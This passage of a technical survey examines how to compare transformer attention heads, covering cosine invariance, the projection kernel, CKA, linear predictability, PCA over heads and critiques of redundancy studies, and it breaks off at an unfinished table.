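$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + b)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = s_{ij} + \frac{q_i \cdot b}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The added term does not depend on $j$, so the softmax cancels it, just as scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0.

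The mean key can therefore take any value without affecting attention. Suppose a head has keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), with mean (0.5, 0.5). Adding (−1, −1) to both gives (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with mean (−0.5, −0.5). The two sets of keys produce identical attention weights for every query, yet their means have a cosine similarity of −1. Comparing keys averaged over tokens may therefore mean comparing something that has no effect on the model. Subtracting each head's mean key first removes the problem, but leaves nothing to compare if the feature vector was just that mean.

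The argument doesn't apply to queries, because adding $b$ to every query adds $b \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ to the score, and this term varies from key to key. Cordonnier and colleagues use this difference to show that a model without rotary embeddings could drop its key biases without consequence, whereas its query biases make some tokens attract attention from every position.

It also doesn't apply to keys before a rotary embedding. The model then rotates $b$ by a different angle at each position, so the added term depends on the distance between the tokens. This is why Jonasson could recover one head's preference for nearby tokens from mean keys taken before the rotation.

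### The coordinates that training happens to choose

Yao and colleagues accept that the cosines between a trained model's queries are facts about that model, even if other weights would do the same job. But they point out that these facts concern the weights and the training procedure, not the function the model computes. Anyone who wants to generalize from the cosines has to show that they recur across random seeds and training runs, which Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

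Their main example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity within a head. Two versions of a model with identical outputs, related by a suitable $M$, could discard different tokens under this rule. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works well in practice, only the geometric explanation for its success. They propose a distance between keys that doesn't depend on $M$:

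$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = (k_1 - k_2)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]\, (k_1 - k_2)$$

The middle factor is the average of $q q^\top$ over the head's queries. Apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, $d^2$ is the mean squared change in score when one key replaces the other. If all of a head's queries lie along the first coordinate, every query gives the keys (1, 5) and (1, −5) the same score, so the distance between them is 0 even though their cosine is −0.92. When the queries are spread evenly in all directions and the keys have equal lengths, the distance ranks pairs of keys in the same order as cosine similarity, so the original rule is a special case.

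This distance compares keys within one head. Comparisons between heads need other measures.

### Cosines that work across heads

Cosine similarity is safe when the numbers it compares don't depend on $M$ or $N$. For two matrices $X$ and $Y$ of the same size, it is

$$\cos(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(X^\top Y)}{\|X\|_F\, \|Y\|_F}$$

where the trace in the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|X\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

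Attention patterns and head outputs can both be compared across heads. In some models, rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the predictions, but it rotates the outputs of all heads together, so the cosines between them stay the same.

Applied to the QK matrices $B = W_Q^\top W_K$ of two heads, the formula gives the normalized Frobenius product, the similarity behind the PCA over heads by O'Neill and colleagues. It ranges from −1 to 1 and requires no text. It is also cheap to compute, since

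$$\mathrm{tr}(B_a^\top B_b) = \mathrm{tr}\big[(W_{Q,a} W_{Q,b}^\top)(W_{K,b} W_{K,a}^\top)\big]$$

and both factors on the right are only 64 by 64. In GPT-2 small, $B$ has 768² entries, so the product for two heads with independent random weights has a standard deviation of about 1/768 = 0.0013. A value of 0.05 would look negligible as a cosine between two queries, but here it is far above chance. The same formula works for OV matrices.

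The product doesn't depend on the overall size of $B$, although a larger $B$ makes a head's attention sharper. As with OV matrices, it also gives full weight to directions that are rarely used in real text. If all the residual vectors in a text share a fixed component, the part of $B$ that reads this component from the attended token has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. Comparing the scores themselves on real text, after subtracting the mean of each row, avoids the last two problems but makes the result depend on the text.

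In models with rotary embeddings, $B$ describes only the scores at distance 0. At distance $\Delta$ the relevant matrix is $B(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$, which can be very different. After three tokens, the fastest plane has almost reversed (the cosine of 3 radians is −0.99). Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much this matters for a single head:

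$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\|B(\Delta) - B(0)\|_F^2}{\|B(0)\|_F^2}, \qquad \Delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the scores don't depend on position at any distance up to the model's context length, and comparing $B(0)$ between heads is enough. If $\rho$ is large, an analyst should compare the heads at several distances. Bento notes that $\rho$ is also sensitive to constants that the softmax cancels.

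The models that O'Neill and colleagues trained normalize queries and keys after the projection. This makes the score depend on the lengths of $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$ as well as on $B$, so two heads with the same QK matrix can attend differently.

### The projection kernel

Multiplying $W_Q$ by $M$ mixes its 64 rows but doesn't change the 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that they span. This subspace contains the directions that the head's queries respond to, and it has common coordinates for all heads. (*Multi-Head Attention* remarks that two heads related by a rotation can have orthogonal subspaces, but this is a slip, because the rotation leaves the subspace exactly where it was.)

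Yamagiwa and colleagues compare such subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the 64th. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

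The columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. We must compute these vectors first, because the singular values of the product of two heads' raw key weights depend on $M$. For this reason, Yao and colleagues criticize an analysis that used that product.

The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones. If two subspaces share 10 directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. Random subspaces also overlap a little. A random direction in GPT-2 small has on average 64/768 = 1/12 of its squared length inside a given head's subspace, and 64 such directions give a mean of

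$$\frac{64^2}{768} = 5.33$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximation for random subspaces that gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. A kernel of 6 is only 9% of the maximum, but it is about six standard deviations above the random mean. This shouldn't serve as a significance test, because in GPT-2 small the observed values had a different spread from the random ones even for the pairing closest to random, value weights with output weights.

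The projection kernel ignores the size of the weights, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one. The Composition Score instead gives more weight to strong directions. Across pairs of heads from different layers of GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones an analyst would pick out, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. The projection kernel also recovered known classes of heads better than the Composition Score did.

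The kernel doesn't measure how a head matches queries with keys. If we reverse the sign of $W_Q$, every score changes sign, so the head attends most to the tokens it previously attended to least. The query and key subspaces are unchanged, so the kernel is still 64 for both comparisons. The normalized Frobenius product of the original and reversed QK matrices is −1, which is a good reason to report it along with the kernel.

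### CKA

Centred kernel alignment compares the vectors that two heads produce on the same text. Let $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ have one row per token, with each column centred. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Z_a^\top Z_b\|_F^2}{\|Z_a^\top Z_a\|_F\, \|Z_b^\top Z_b\|_F}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of tokens that are close together in one head are also close together in the other, and pairs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. It ignores rotations and overall scale, so it gives the right answer in the quarter-turn example.

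However, CKA changes when individual coordinates are stretched, so it only partly solves the problem for queries, keys and values. Take two heads with identical queries that vary equally and independently in two coordinates. Their CKA is 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of one head's queries by 10 and divide the first coordinate of its keys by 10, its attention stays the same but the CKA falls to 101/(100 × 1.414) = 0.71. CKA is safe for head outputs, and for queries and keys in models where normalization leaves only rotations.

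CKA has two other weaknesses, whatever kind of vector it compares. With few tokens, it is high even for unrelated heads. Two sets of independent random vectors of width 64 have a CKA of about 0.06 with 1,000 tokens but about 0.39 with 100. A single token with very long vectors can also raise CKA. If one of the 1,000 tokens has a vector of length 100 in both heads, while the others have a typical length of 8, the CKA of the otherwise unrelated heads rises from 0.06 to about 0.55. The first token of a text can easily be such an outlier. Shuffling the tokens of one head gives a baseline CKA for unrelated heads, and repeating the calculation without the longest vectors shows whether they were raising the result.

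### Predicting one head from another

The last measure asks how well a linear map $W$ can predict one head's vectors from another's:

$$R^2_{a \to b} = 1 - \min_W \frac{\|Z_b - Z_a W\|_F^2}{\|Z_b\|_F^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means that head $a$'s vectors contain everything needed to reconstruct head $b$'s. The map can undo any $M$ in head $a$, so $R^2$ does not depend on the predicting head's coordinates. It does depend on the predicted head's coordinates, except for rotation and overall scale, because stretching $Z_b$ unevenly changes how much each direction counts towards the error. Using head outputs as the target avoids this dependence.

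$R^2$ also depends on which head is used to predict the other. Suppose head $a$ varies equally in two directions and head $b$ varies in only one of them. Head $a$ predicts head $b$ perfectly, but head $b$ predicts head $a$ with an $R^2$ of only 0.5. Comparing the two values can be useful because it shows which head carries the extra information.

Canonical correlation analysis finds the pairs of directions along which two sets of vectors correlate most strongly. Its result doesn't change when an invertible linear map is applied to either set, but this invariance means it needs many tokens. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues that no measure with this invariance can distinguish two full-rank sets of vectors that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. $R^2$ has a similar limit. With 64 predictors, unrelated vectors give an average $R^2$ of about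 0.06 on 1,000 tokens, about 0.65 on 100, and 1 on 65. Fitting the map on some tokens and calculating $R^2$ on others solves this problem.

Even on held-out tokens, one head can predict another's queries simply because all heads in a layer read the same residual stream. If the stream varied along only 64 directions, almost any head could predict every other head's queries perfectly, regardless of what either head did with the information. A fair baseline replaces the predicting head with a random projection of the same width, and only the improvement over this baseline is evidence about that head.

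| Measure | Head coordinates it ignores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of attention patterns | All | What the head copies |
| Cosine of head outputs | All | Where the head attends |
| Normalized Frobenius product of QK matrices | All | Sharpness of attention; which directions real text uses; effects of distance under rotary embeddings |
| Projection kernel | All | How queries match keys; strength of each direction |
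| CKA | Rotation and overall scale | Similarity hidden by stretching |
| $R^2$ of a linear map | All in the predicting head; rotation and overall scale in the predicted head | Nonlinear relations; whether the model uses the shared information |

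## Measuring redundancy with pairwise similarity

To look for redundant heads, researchers compute a similarity score for every pair of heads, arrange the scores in a table with one row and one column per head, and compare them with a null, the scores they would expect from unrelated heads. Studies reach different conclusions about how redundant heads are, partly because they use different nulls and compare different vectors.

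### Reading the table of scores

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, of which only 792 are within the same layer. An average over all pairs therefore mostly describes heads in different layers, so it is better to analyze the two kinds of pair separately. Heads in the same layer read the same input and add to the residual stream at the same point, so one could in principle replace another. When two heads are in different layers, the later head can read what the earlier one wrote. Similar outputs may then mean that the later head reinforces the earlier one, and a strongly negative cosine may mean that it partly cancels the earlier head's output.

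The mean of a block can hide redundancy. Take a layer of 12 heads that form six pairs of exact copies, with a cosine of 0 between heads from different pairs. Six of its 66 pairs have a cosine of 1, so the mean is 6/66, or about 0.09. A layer where every pair has a cosine of 0.09 has the same mean. In the first layer, we could remove one head from each pair of copies and double the output of the other without changing the layer's output, but the second layer has no copies to remove. Positive and negative cosines also cancel in a mean. It is therefore worth reporting the spread within each block, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and each head's cosine with its closest match.

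A head's closest match needs its own random baseline, because the highest of several random scores is higher than a typical one. Cosines between random vectors in 64 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.125. Each head in GPT-2 small shares its layer with 11 others, and the highest of 11 random cosines averages about 0.2. The highest of 10,296, the number of pairs among all 144 heads in the model, is usually between 0.4 and 0.5.

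Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because real activations share means and large coordinates that can raise their cosine similarity. Shuffling one head's tokens avoids this problem by preserving both. An untrained copy of the model shows how much similarity the architecture alone produces, but its weights and activations both differ from the trained model's. A random projection of the trained residual stream keeps the activations and replaces only the head's weights.

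### Attention patterns never have a cosine of zero

For attention patterns, the causal mask sets a minimum. Let $A$ and $B$ be the patterns of two heads on $n$ tokens. The first row of each is a single weight of 1, so it adds 1 to the dot product, and the other rows can't subtract anything. Each row has a squared length of at most 1, so neither pattern is longer than $\sqrt{n}$. It follows that

$$\cos(A, B) \ge \frac{1}{n}$$

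The cosine equals $1/n$ when both heads put all their weight on one token in every row and agree only on the first row. Unrelated heads will usually score higher because row $i$ has only $i$ tokens to choose from, so they often agree by chance in the early rows. If two heads each pick one token at random in every row, their expected cosine is $H_n/n$, where $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. If one head picks a single token per row and the other spreads its attention evenly, the cosine is $\sqrt{H_n/n}$ whichever tokens the first head picks.

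| Tokens | Agree only on the first row | Random single tokens | Single token against even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Two heads that both spread their attention evenly have a cosine of 1, whatever the length of the text. A cosine of 0.5 between two patterns can therefore be high or low, depending on the text's length and how sharply the heads attend.

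The score rises further when many tokens in both heads attend to the same earlier token, which appears as a column in each head's attention pattern. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) found that nearly all heads in the last layers had similar column-shaped patterns. Two heads with the same columns have a high cosine even if they copy different information from those tokens.

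Choosing the best match for each attention pattern also raises the average cosine similarity. *IAM* (2025), a method that maps attention patterns from a small model to a larger one, paired the most similar patterns of Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B and found an average cosine of 0.954. For models from different series, the average was 0.568. This gives a rough idea of how similar patterns are in less closely related models, though the models also split text into different tokens, which probably lowered the average.

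A stricter null baseline for attention patterns would be the similarity between the two heads when they run on different prompts of the same length. The mask, the attention sink and any preference for nearby tokens still contribute to this baseline, so only similarity above it would show that the heads respond alike to content.

### Training the same architecture again

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, by Bali, Stanley and colleagues, used the cosine similarity of attention patterns to test whether retraining a model from new random weights produces the same heads. It covered 26 combinations of architecture and optimizer. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, trained with Adam or with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimizer. Bali and colleagues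 trained each small combination 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small 5 times, for a total of 1,210 models.

For each head $a$ in one model, they looked for the most similar head $b$ in the same layer of every retrained model $n$:

$$S_a = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{b}\; \overline{\cos}\big(A_a, A_b^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of trained copies and the bar denotes an average over 100 prompts. They called $S_a$ the head's stability.

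In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly, but a larger pool of candidates would do that anyway, and most best matches still came from a similar depth. By the same cosine measure, middle-layer heads were also the least similar to their neighbours within a single model.

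The score for similarity within a layer has a small flaw. The text describes comparing each head with the other heads in its layer, but the formula also compares the head with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. If the true average with the other heads is 0.4, the formula gives 0.475 for a layer of 8 heads and 0.4375 for a layer of 16. This doesn't affect comparisons between layers of one model, but it makes models with fewer heads per layer look more redundant.

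A bigger concern is that both results may partly reflect how sharply heads attend. Two heads that spread their attention evenly match perfectly even if neither has a specific function, while sharp heads match only if they attend to the same tokens. If middle-layer heads attend more sharply, they will look less stable and more distinct on this measure, even if retraining reproduces their functions just as well.

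Consistent with this explanation, Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable in all 18 architectures with at least 4 layers, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. The correlations for two-layer models are exactly 1 or −1 and uninformative, because a line passes through any two points. Other things equal, larger query weights give larger scores and sharper attention. AdamW made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text. Bali and colleagues attribute the added stability to slower growth of the weights, but softer attention could also produce part of it.

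#### How much of the prompt-length effect comes from the mask

Part of the fall in stability between prompts of 5 and 50 words comes from the mask, and we can estimate how much. Suppose two sharp heads agree fully on the first row and have an average similarity of $c$ on the others. Their cosine is then

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}$$

For $c = 0.7$, this is 0.76 with 5 tokens and 0.71 with 50. In general, the forced first row accounts for a fall of $0.18(1 - c)$, which is small for well-matched heads. The short rows that follow add to it. If two heads truly agree on 70% of rows and pick random tokens on the rest, the expected cosine falls from 0.84 to 0.73. (These figures slightly overstate the effect, because a prompt of 5 words usually has more than 5 tokens.)

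The mask can therefore cause a fall of about 0.1 at this level of agreement, and more where agreement is lower, as in the middle layers. A fall larger than the mask can produce would be evidence that heads in retrained models respond differently to longer text. When a head spreads its attention evenly, its later rows are short vectors, so the first row matters even in long prompts. At 50 tokens, the first row still makes up 22% of the pattern's squared length.

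#### Other evidence in the study

Bali and colleagues also conclude that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that feed it, but they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine of attention patterns. The two scores have different floors and respond to different changes, so a CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 would not show that the stream is more stable.

They then set each head's output to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to be negative in deeper layers, meaning that zeroing the less stable heads there tended to raise perplexity more. Most of these models have only 8 to 16 heads per layer. With 8 heads, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and with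 16, 0.50, so this is weak evidence that unstable heads are important.

Finally, the paper maps each head of each trained model as a point. For every head, it measures the distances between the head's outputs on different prompts, then places heads with similar tables of distances near each other. Heads at the same relative depth clustered together across architectures, which the paper takes to mean that depth determines a head's function more than architecture does. A simpler explanation is that heads at the same depth read residual streams at a similar stage of processing. If two prompts have similar streams at that stage, most heads will give them similar outputs, so the map could be ordered by depth even if the heads at each depth did different things.

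### When attention weights can be negative

The floor for attention patterns depends on the weights never being negative. This complicates Kong and colleagues' comparison of a standard transformer with the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one attention pattern from another.

Suppose two standard heads each give half their attention to the first token and half to a token of their own. The cosine between their attention rows is 0.5. Now suppose each head subtracts 0.8 times a second pattern, which gives half its weight to the first token and half to another token unique to that head. Each head's weight on the first token falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while its own token keeps a weight of 0.5 and the token from the second pattern gets −0.4. The cosine drops to 0.02 because the subtraction removed most of the weight the heads shared, much as centring does. A lower cosine in the subtracting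 design therefore doesn't establish that its heads learned more varied functions.

Kong and colleagues' second measure, CKA, centres the vectors it compares, so a shared constant doesn't affect it in either design. The Differential Transformer's wider heads raise the baseline CKA of unrelated vectors, so that baseline can't explain its lower CKA. Since the Differential Transformer usually has half as many heads, each twice as wide, they also trained a standard model with that shape. Its attention patterns were no less redundant than those of the standard model with more heads, so the shape alone doesn't explain the lower cosines.

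The design with lower similarity performed only slightly better. When Kong and colleagues trained both designs on the same data, it averaged 42.9% across 11 language benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for the other design.

### Head outputs in Qwen3-1.7B

*HydraHead* compared the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, and then compared the layers' combined outputs. The similarity between layers changed smoothly with depth. Cosine similarity between heads in the same layer varied widely, and in many layers the lowest value was close to 0. The paper concludes that heads in a layer are not redundant copies.

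The lowest cosine is weak support for that conclusion. If 15 of a layer's 16 heads were near-copies and one was at right angles to them, 105 of the 120 pairs would have a high cosine, but the minimum would still be near 0. The wide range is better evidence, if the outputs are comparable. *HydraHead* defines a head's output as the vector before the output weights are applied, and doesn't mention using a different definition for its cosines. At that stage, only heads that share a set of values have common coordinates, so some of the low cosines could come from arbitrary rotations.

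The paper's other test avoids this problem. It converted each head's contribution into predictions over the vocabulary, and the 16 heads of a middle or late layer favoured many different tokens.

Smooth layers and varied heads are also what simple addition would produce. Suppose each layer has $h$ heads whose outputs have equal length, and any two heads, in the same layer or in different ones, have a cosine of $\rho$. Adding up the heads in each layer gives two layer outputs with a cosine of

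$$\frac{h\rho}{1 + (h-1)\rho}$$

Suppose two layers each have 16 heads, and all the head outputs have equal norm and a pairwise cosine similarity of $\rho = 0.2$, both within and across layers. The summed outputs of the two layers then have a cosine similarity of $16\rho/(1 + 15\rho) = 3.2/4 = 0.8$, because the small component that all heads share adds up while their differences largely average out. Strong similarity between layers is therefore weak evidence that individual heads are similar.

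### Predicting keys and values from other heads

The strongest claim of redundancy is about the vectors inside heads. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the queries, keys and values of Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B on 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens per model. For each pair of heads, it fitted the linear map that best predicts one head's vectors from the other's and calculated the map's $R^2$. The predicting head had to be in the same layer as the target or an earlier one.

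The paper's figures for single predictors are inconsistent. One passage gives a median $R^2$ of 0.57 for Llama's keys, with 75% of pairs above 0.5. Another gives a median of about 0.50. An appendix table that doesn't name the model gives averages between 0.25 and 0.29. If 75% of pairs exceeded 0.5, the average would be at least 0.375, so the table must describe a different model or selection of pairs.

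For its main result, the study took the heads with the highest individual scores for each target head and fitted a joint map from them to the target. The average $R^2$ for Llama's keys was 0.71 with three predicting heads and 0.76 with five. On school mathematics problems, the median with five was about 0.85. Overfitting contributes little to these scores. Keys in Llama 3.1 8B have 128 numbers, so five heads supply 640 predictors, which would explain only about 2% of the variance of unrelated vectors on 30,000 tokens.

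#### How predictability grows during training

In an untrained version of Llama, the average $R^2$ between two heads' keys was below 0.05. The study tracked how this changes with training using copies of OLMo-2 saved during training, up to about 4 trillion tokens. Heads' keys became steadily better at predicting those of other heads in the same layer, while strong links between layers peaked early and then declined.

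The study then measured whether the weights of the heads in a layer had come to share directions:

$$\mathrm{OD} = \sum_{a} \mathrm{rank}(W_{K,a}) - \mathrm{rank}\big([W_{K,1}, \dots, W_{K,H}]\big)$$

The overlap dimension is the sum of the heads' ranks minus the rank of their joined weights. If two heads of width 64 share exactly 10 directions, their ranks add up to 128, their joined weights have rank 118, and the overlap dimension is 10. Early in training, each layer had an overlap dimension below 5. It then grew fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, and stayed nearly flat for values.

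Rank is a coarse measure of overlap. If the 10 pairs of directions were one degree apart, the exact overlap dimension would be 0, while the projection kernel would still be close to 10. In practice, the computed rank depends on the cutoff below which the analyst treats a singular value as zero.

#### What rebuilding the heads costs

If other heads can supply a head's keys and values, a model doesn't need to store them. The study tested this by storing the keys and values of half the heads and rebuilding the rest with the fitted maps, which halves the memory they take up. These are the average accuracies on five benchmarks:

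| Model | Original | Half the heads rebuilt | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 58.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6% | 58.1% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 45.8% | 9.9 |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. Qwen3-32B gained almost a point on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lost 8.7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Llama lost 14.2 points on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad exam.

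In a separate test on mathematics with the instruction-tuned version of Llama, rebuilding only the keys lowered the score by 2.0 points, rebuilding only the values by 4.3, and rebuilding both by 6.7. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction is good enough, since the variance the map doesn't explain can include information the model depends on.

### Overlapping weights or a narrow residual stream

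*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* attributes its results mainly to heads whose weights read from overlapping directions. But heads with unrelated weights can also be linearly predicted from each other if most of the variance in their shared residual stream lies in a few directions.

A dominant direction in the residual stream can make heads with unrelated weights predict each other. Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions and key heads of width 128. If two such heads had independent random weights and the stream varied equally in all directions, one head would predict the other with an $R^2$ of about 128/4096 = 0.03. If one direction instead carried half the variance, with the rest spread equally over the other 4,095, both heads would pick up that direction almost perfectly. The $R^2$ would then rise to about 0.51, which is close to the reported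 median for Llama.

The paper has two controls, and neither rules this out. One is the untrained network, whose residual stream probably varies much more evenly because its token embeddings are random. Training changes both the stream and the weights, so comparing the two models can't show which change matters. The other control is a theorem about heads with random weights. Its proof assumes that $\mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$ is the identity matrix, so the inputs vary equally in all directions. This turns the prediction error into a distance between the two weight matrices, which excludes the alternative explanation by assumption. The theorem's bound is also loose, since for heads of this size it only rules out an $R^2$ above about 0.52.

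The experiments lack a control that predicts the keys from random projections of the trained residual stream instead of from other heads. If random projections predicted the keys nearly as well, the redundancy would be a property of the stream, and if they did much worse, it would be a property of the heads. The memory savings would be the same in either case.

Some of the paper's results help distinguish between the explanations. Values were also predictable, even though the overlap dimension of their weights hardly grew, which suggests that much of their predictability comes from the stream. The tests on different kinds of text support the same explanation. If one head's weights were an exact linear function of another's, a map fitted on any text would work on all text. The original model scored 58.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table gives the accuracy with maps fitted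 on three kinds of text.

| Rebuilt | Maps fitted on code | On mathematics | On psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the key heads | 45.7% | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Half the value heads | 49.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |

For values, maps fitted on code worked best, and maps fitted on psychology lost another 14 points. For keys, fitting on code gave no advantage. This is consistent with key heads sharing directions in their weights, and with value heads being predictable mainly because of the directions a given text uses. The evidence is only suggestive, because the model may just tolerate errors in keys better.

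The shift towards prediction within layers is harder to interpret. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 key heads, so earlier layers supply most of the candidates, and chance alone would place the best predictor in another layer about 88% of the time. Chance therefore doesn't explain why most links later fall within layers. But heads in the same layer receive the same input and may also have overlapping weights, and either could explain the shift.

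### How heads can be both redundant and diverse

Heads with redundant keys can still have different attention patterns. In grouped-query attention, for example, two query heads in the same group have identical keys, so each head's keys predict the other's with an $R^2$ of 1. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the heads' queries are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The first head gives 99.9% of its attention to the first token, and the second head gives 99.9% to the second token.

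Their QK matrices can be completely different too. If the two query matrices read from perpendicular sets of directions, $W_{Q,a} W_{Q,b}^\top$ is zero, and so is the normalized Frobenius product of the QK matrices. PCA with one point per head can therefore reveal nearly independent QK matrices even when the heads' keys are highly predictable.

Heads can also be interchangeable for one purpose only. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up models on long texts by estimating which parts of the text matter and skipping the rest. On texts of about 128,000 tokens, one representative head could make this estimate for all 32 heads of a Llama layer, while a Qwen model needed about four. The heads therefore pick out broadly the same parts of a text as important, but they may still weight the tokens in those parts differently and copy different information from them.

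Some definitions of redundancy test each head individually instead of comparing it with other heads. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), which studies models that process both text and images, uses two such definitions. A head is causally redundant if replacing its output with one from an altered input barely changes the layer's combined attention output. It is information redundant if its information content barely changes when the input gains image or text tokens. A head can meet either definition without resembling any other head. Conversely, two identical heads have a cosine similarity of 1, but if each supplies half of a signal the model depends on, neither is causally redundant, because replacing either one changes the layer's output.

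## PCA with one point per head

PCA can turn a table of pairwise scores into a plot with one point per head, where similar heads lie close together. The eigenvalues show how many independent directions the heads differ in.

### From dot products to a map

There are usually far fewer heads than dimensions, so PCA can start from the table of dot products between heads instead of the much larger covariance matrix. Both give the same map.

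Let $z_a$ be the feature vector of head $a$, and let $H$ be the number of heads. The first step is to compute $G_{ab} = z_a \cdot z_b$ for every pair. The second is to centre the table:

$$\tilde{G}_{ab} = G_{ab} - \frac{1}{H}\sum_c G_{ac} - \frac{1}{H}\sum_c G_{cb} + \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{c,d} G_{cd}$$

This subtracts the average of row $a$ and the average of column $b$, then adds back the average of the whole table. The result equals the dot product we would get by first subtracting the average head from both heads' vectors, so we never have to compute the average head.

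The third step is to find the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and unit-length eigenvectors $u_k$ of the centred table. The coordinate of head $a$ on component $k$ is then $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,u_{k,a}$. Without the factor $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, a component with almost no variance would look as spread out as the first one.

Take three heads A, B and C with feature vectors of length 1. A and B have a cosine of 0.9, and C has a cosine of 0 with both:

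$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.267 & 0.167 & -0.433 \\ 0.167 & 0.267 & -0.433 \\ -0.433 & -0.433 & 0.867 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the centred table are 1.3, 0.1 and 0, so the first component holds 1.3/1.4 = 92.9% of the variance. These are the coordinates:

| Head | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
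| A | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| C | −0.93 | 0 |

The first component separates C from A and B, and the second separates A from B. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so another program might return a mirror image of the map. The map has two dimensions because three points lie in a plane. In general, centring $H$ heads leaves at most $H - 1$ components.

The method needs a table of dot products. Cosines, normalized Frobenius products, projection kernels and CKA scores all qualify, because each is a dot product of some pair of vectors. $R^2$ gives two scores for each pair of heads, and averaging them doesn't guarantee a valid table. For example, no three unit vectors can have cosines of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, because two of them would each be 0.45 from the third but 1.41 from each other. Centring that table gives an eigenvalue of −0.2, and a clearly negative eigenvalue means no map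 can reproduce the scores exactly.

### Effective rank

Effective rank summarizes the eigenvalues in one number, roughly how many directions carry the variance:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_l \lambda_l}$$

If $m$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is $m$. With centring, the three heads have an effective rank of 1.29 out of a possible 2. Without centring, the eigenvalues are 1.9, 1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 2.16 out of a possible 3. The two values have different maximums, so we can't compare them directly.

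Effective rank also differs from ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any variance. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the effective rank of individual weight matrices in GPT-2 small from their singular values. Every matrix had an ordinary rank of 64, but some heads had effective ranks noticeably below that.

### Head diversity in models that share keys

O'Neill and colleagues used this method to check whether their low-rank key-value attention keeps heads as distinct as standard attention does. They trained language models with five attention designs. They compared the QK matrices within each layer at two model sizes, one with 128 million parameters and 6 heads per layer and the other with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer. For each design, they calculated the effective rank before and after centring as a percentage of the number of heads.

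The paper compares five attention designs. One is standard attention. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, and in grouped-query attention, the 18 heads share six sets. Multi-latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector that every head expands in its own way. In the paper's own low-rank design, each head's correction to the shared keys has a rank of 64 or 16, and the heads have a width of 128.

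| Design | 6 heads, uncentred | 6 heads, centred | 18 heads, uncentred | 18 heads, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
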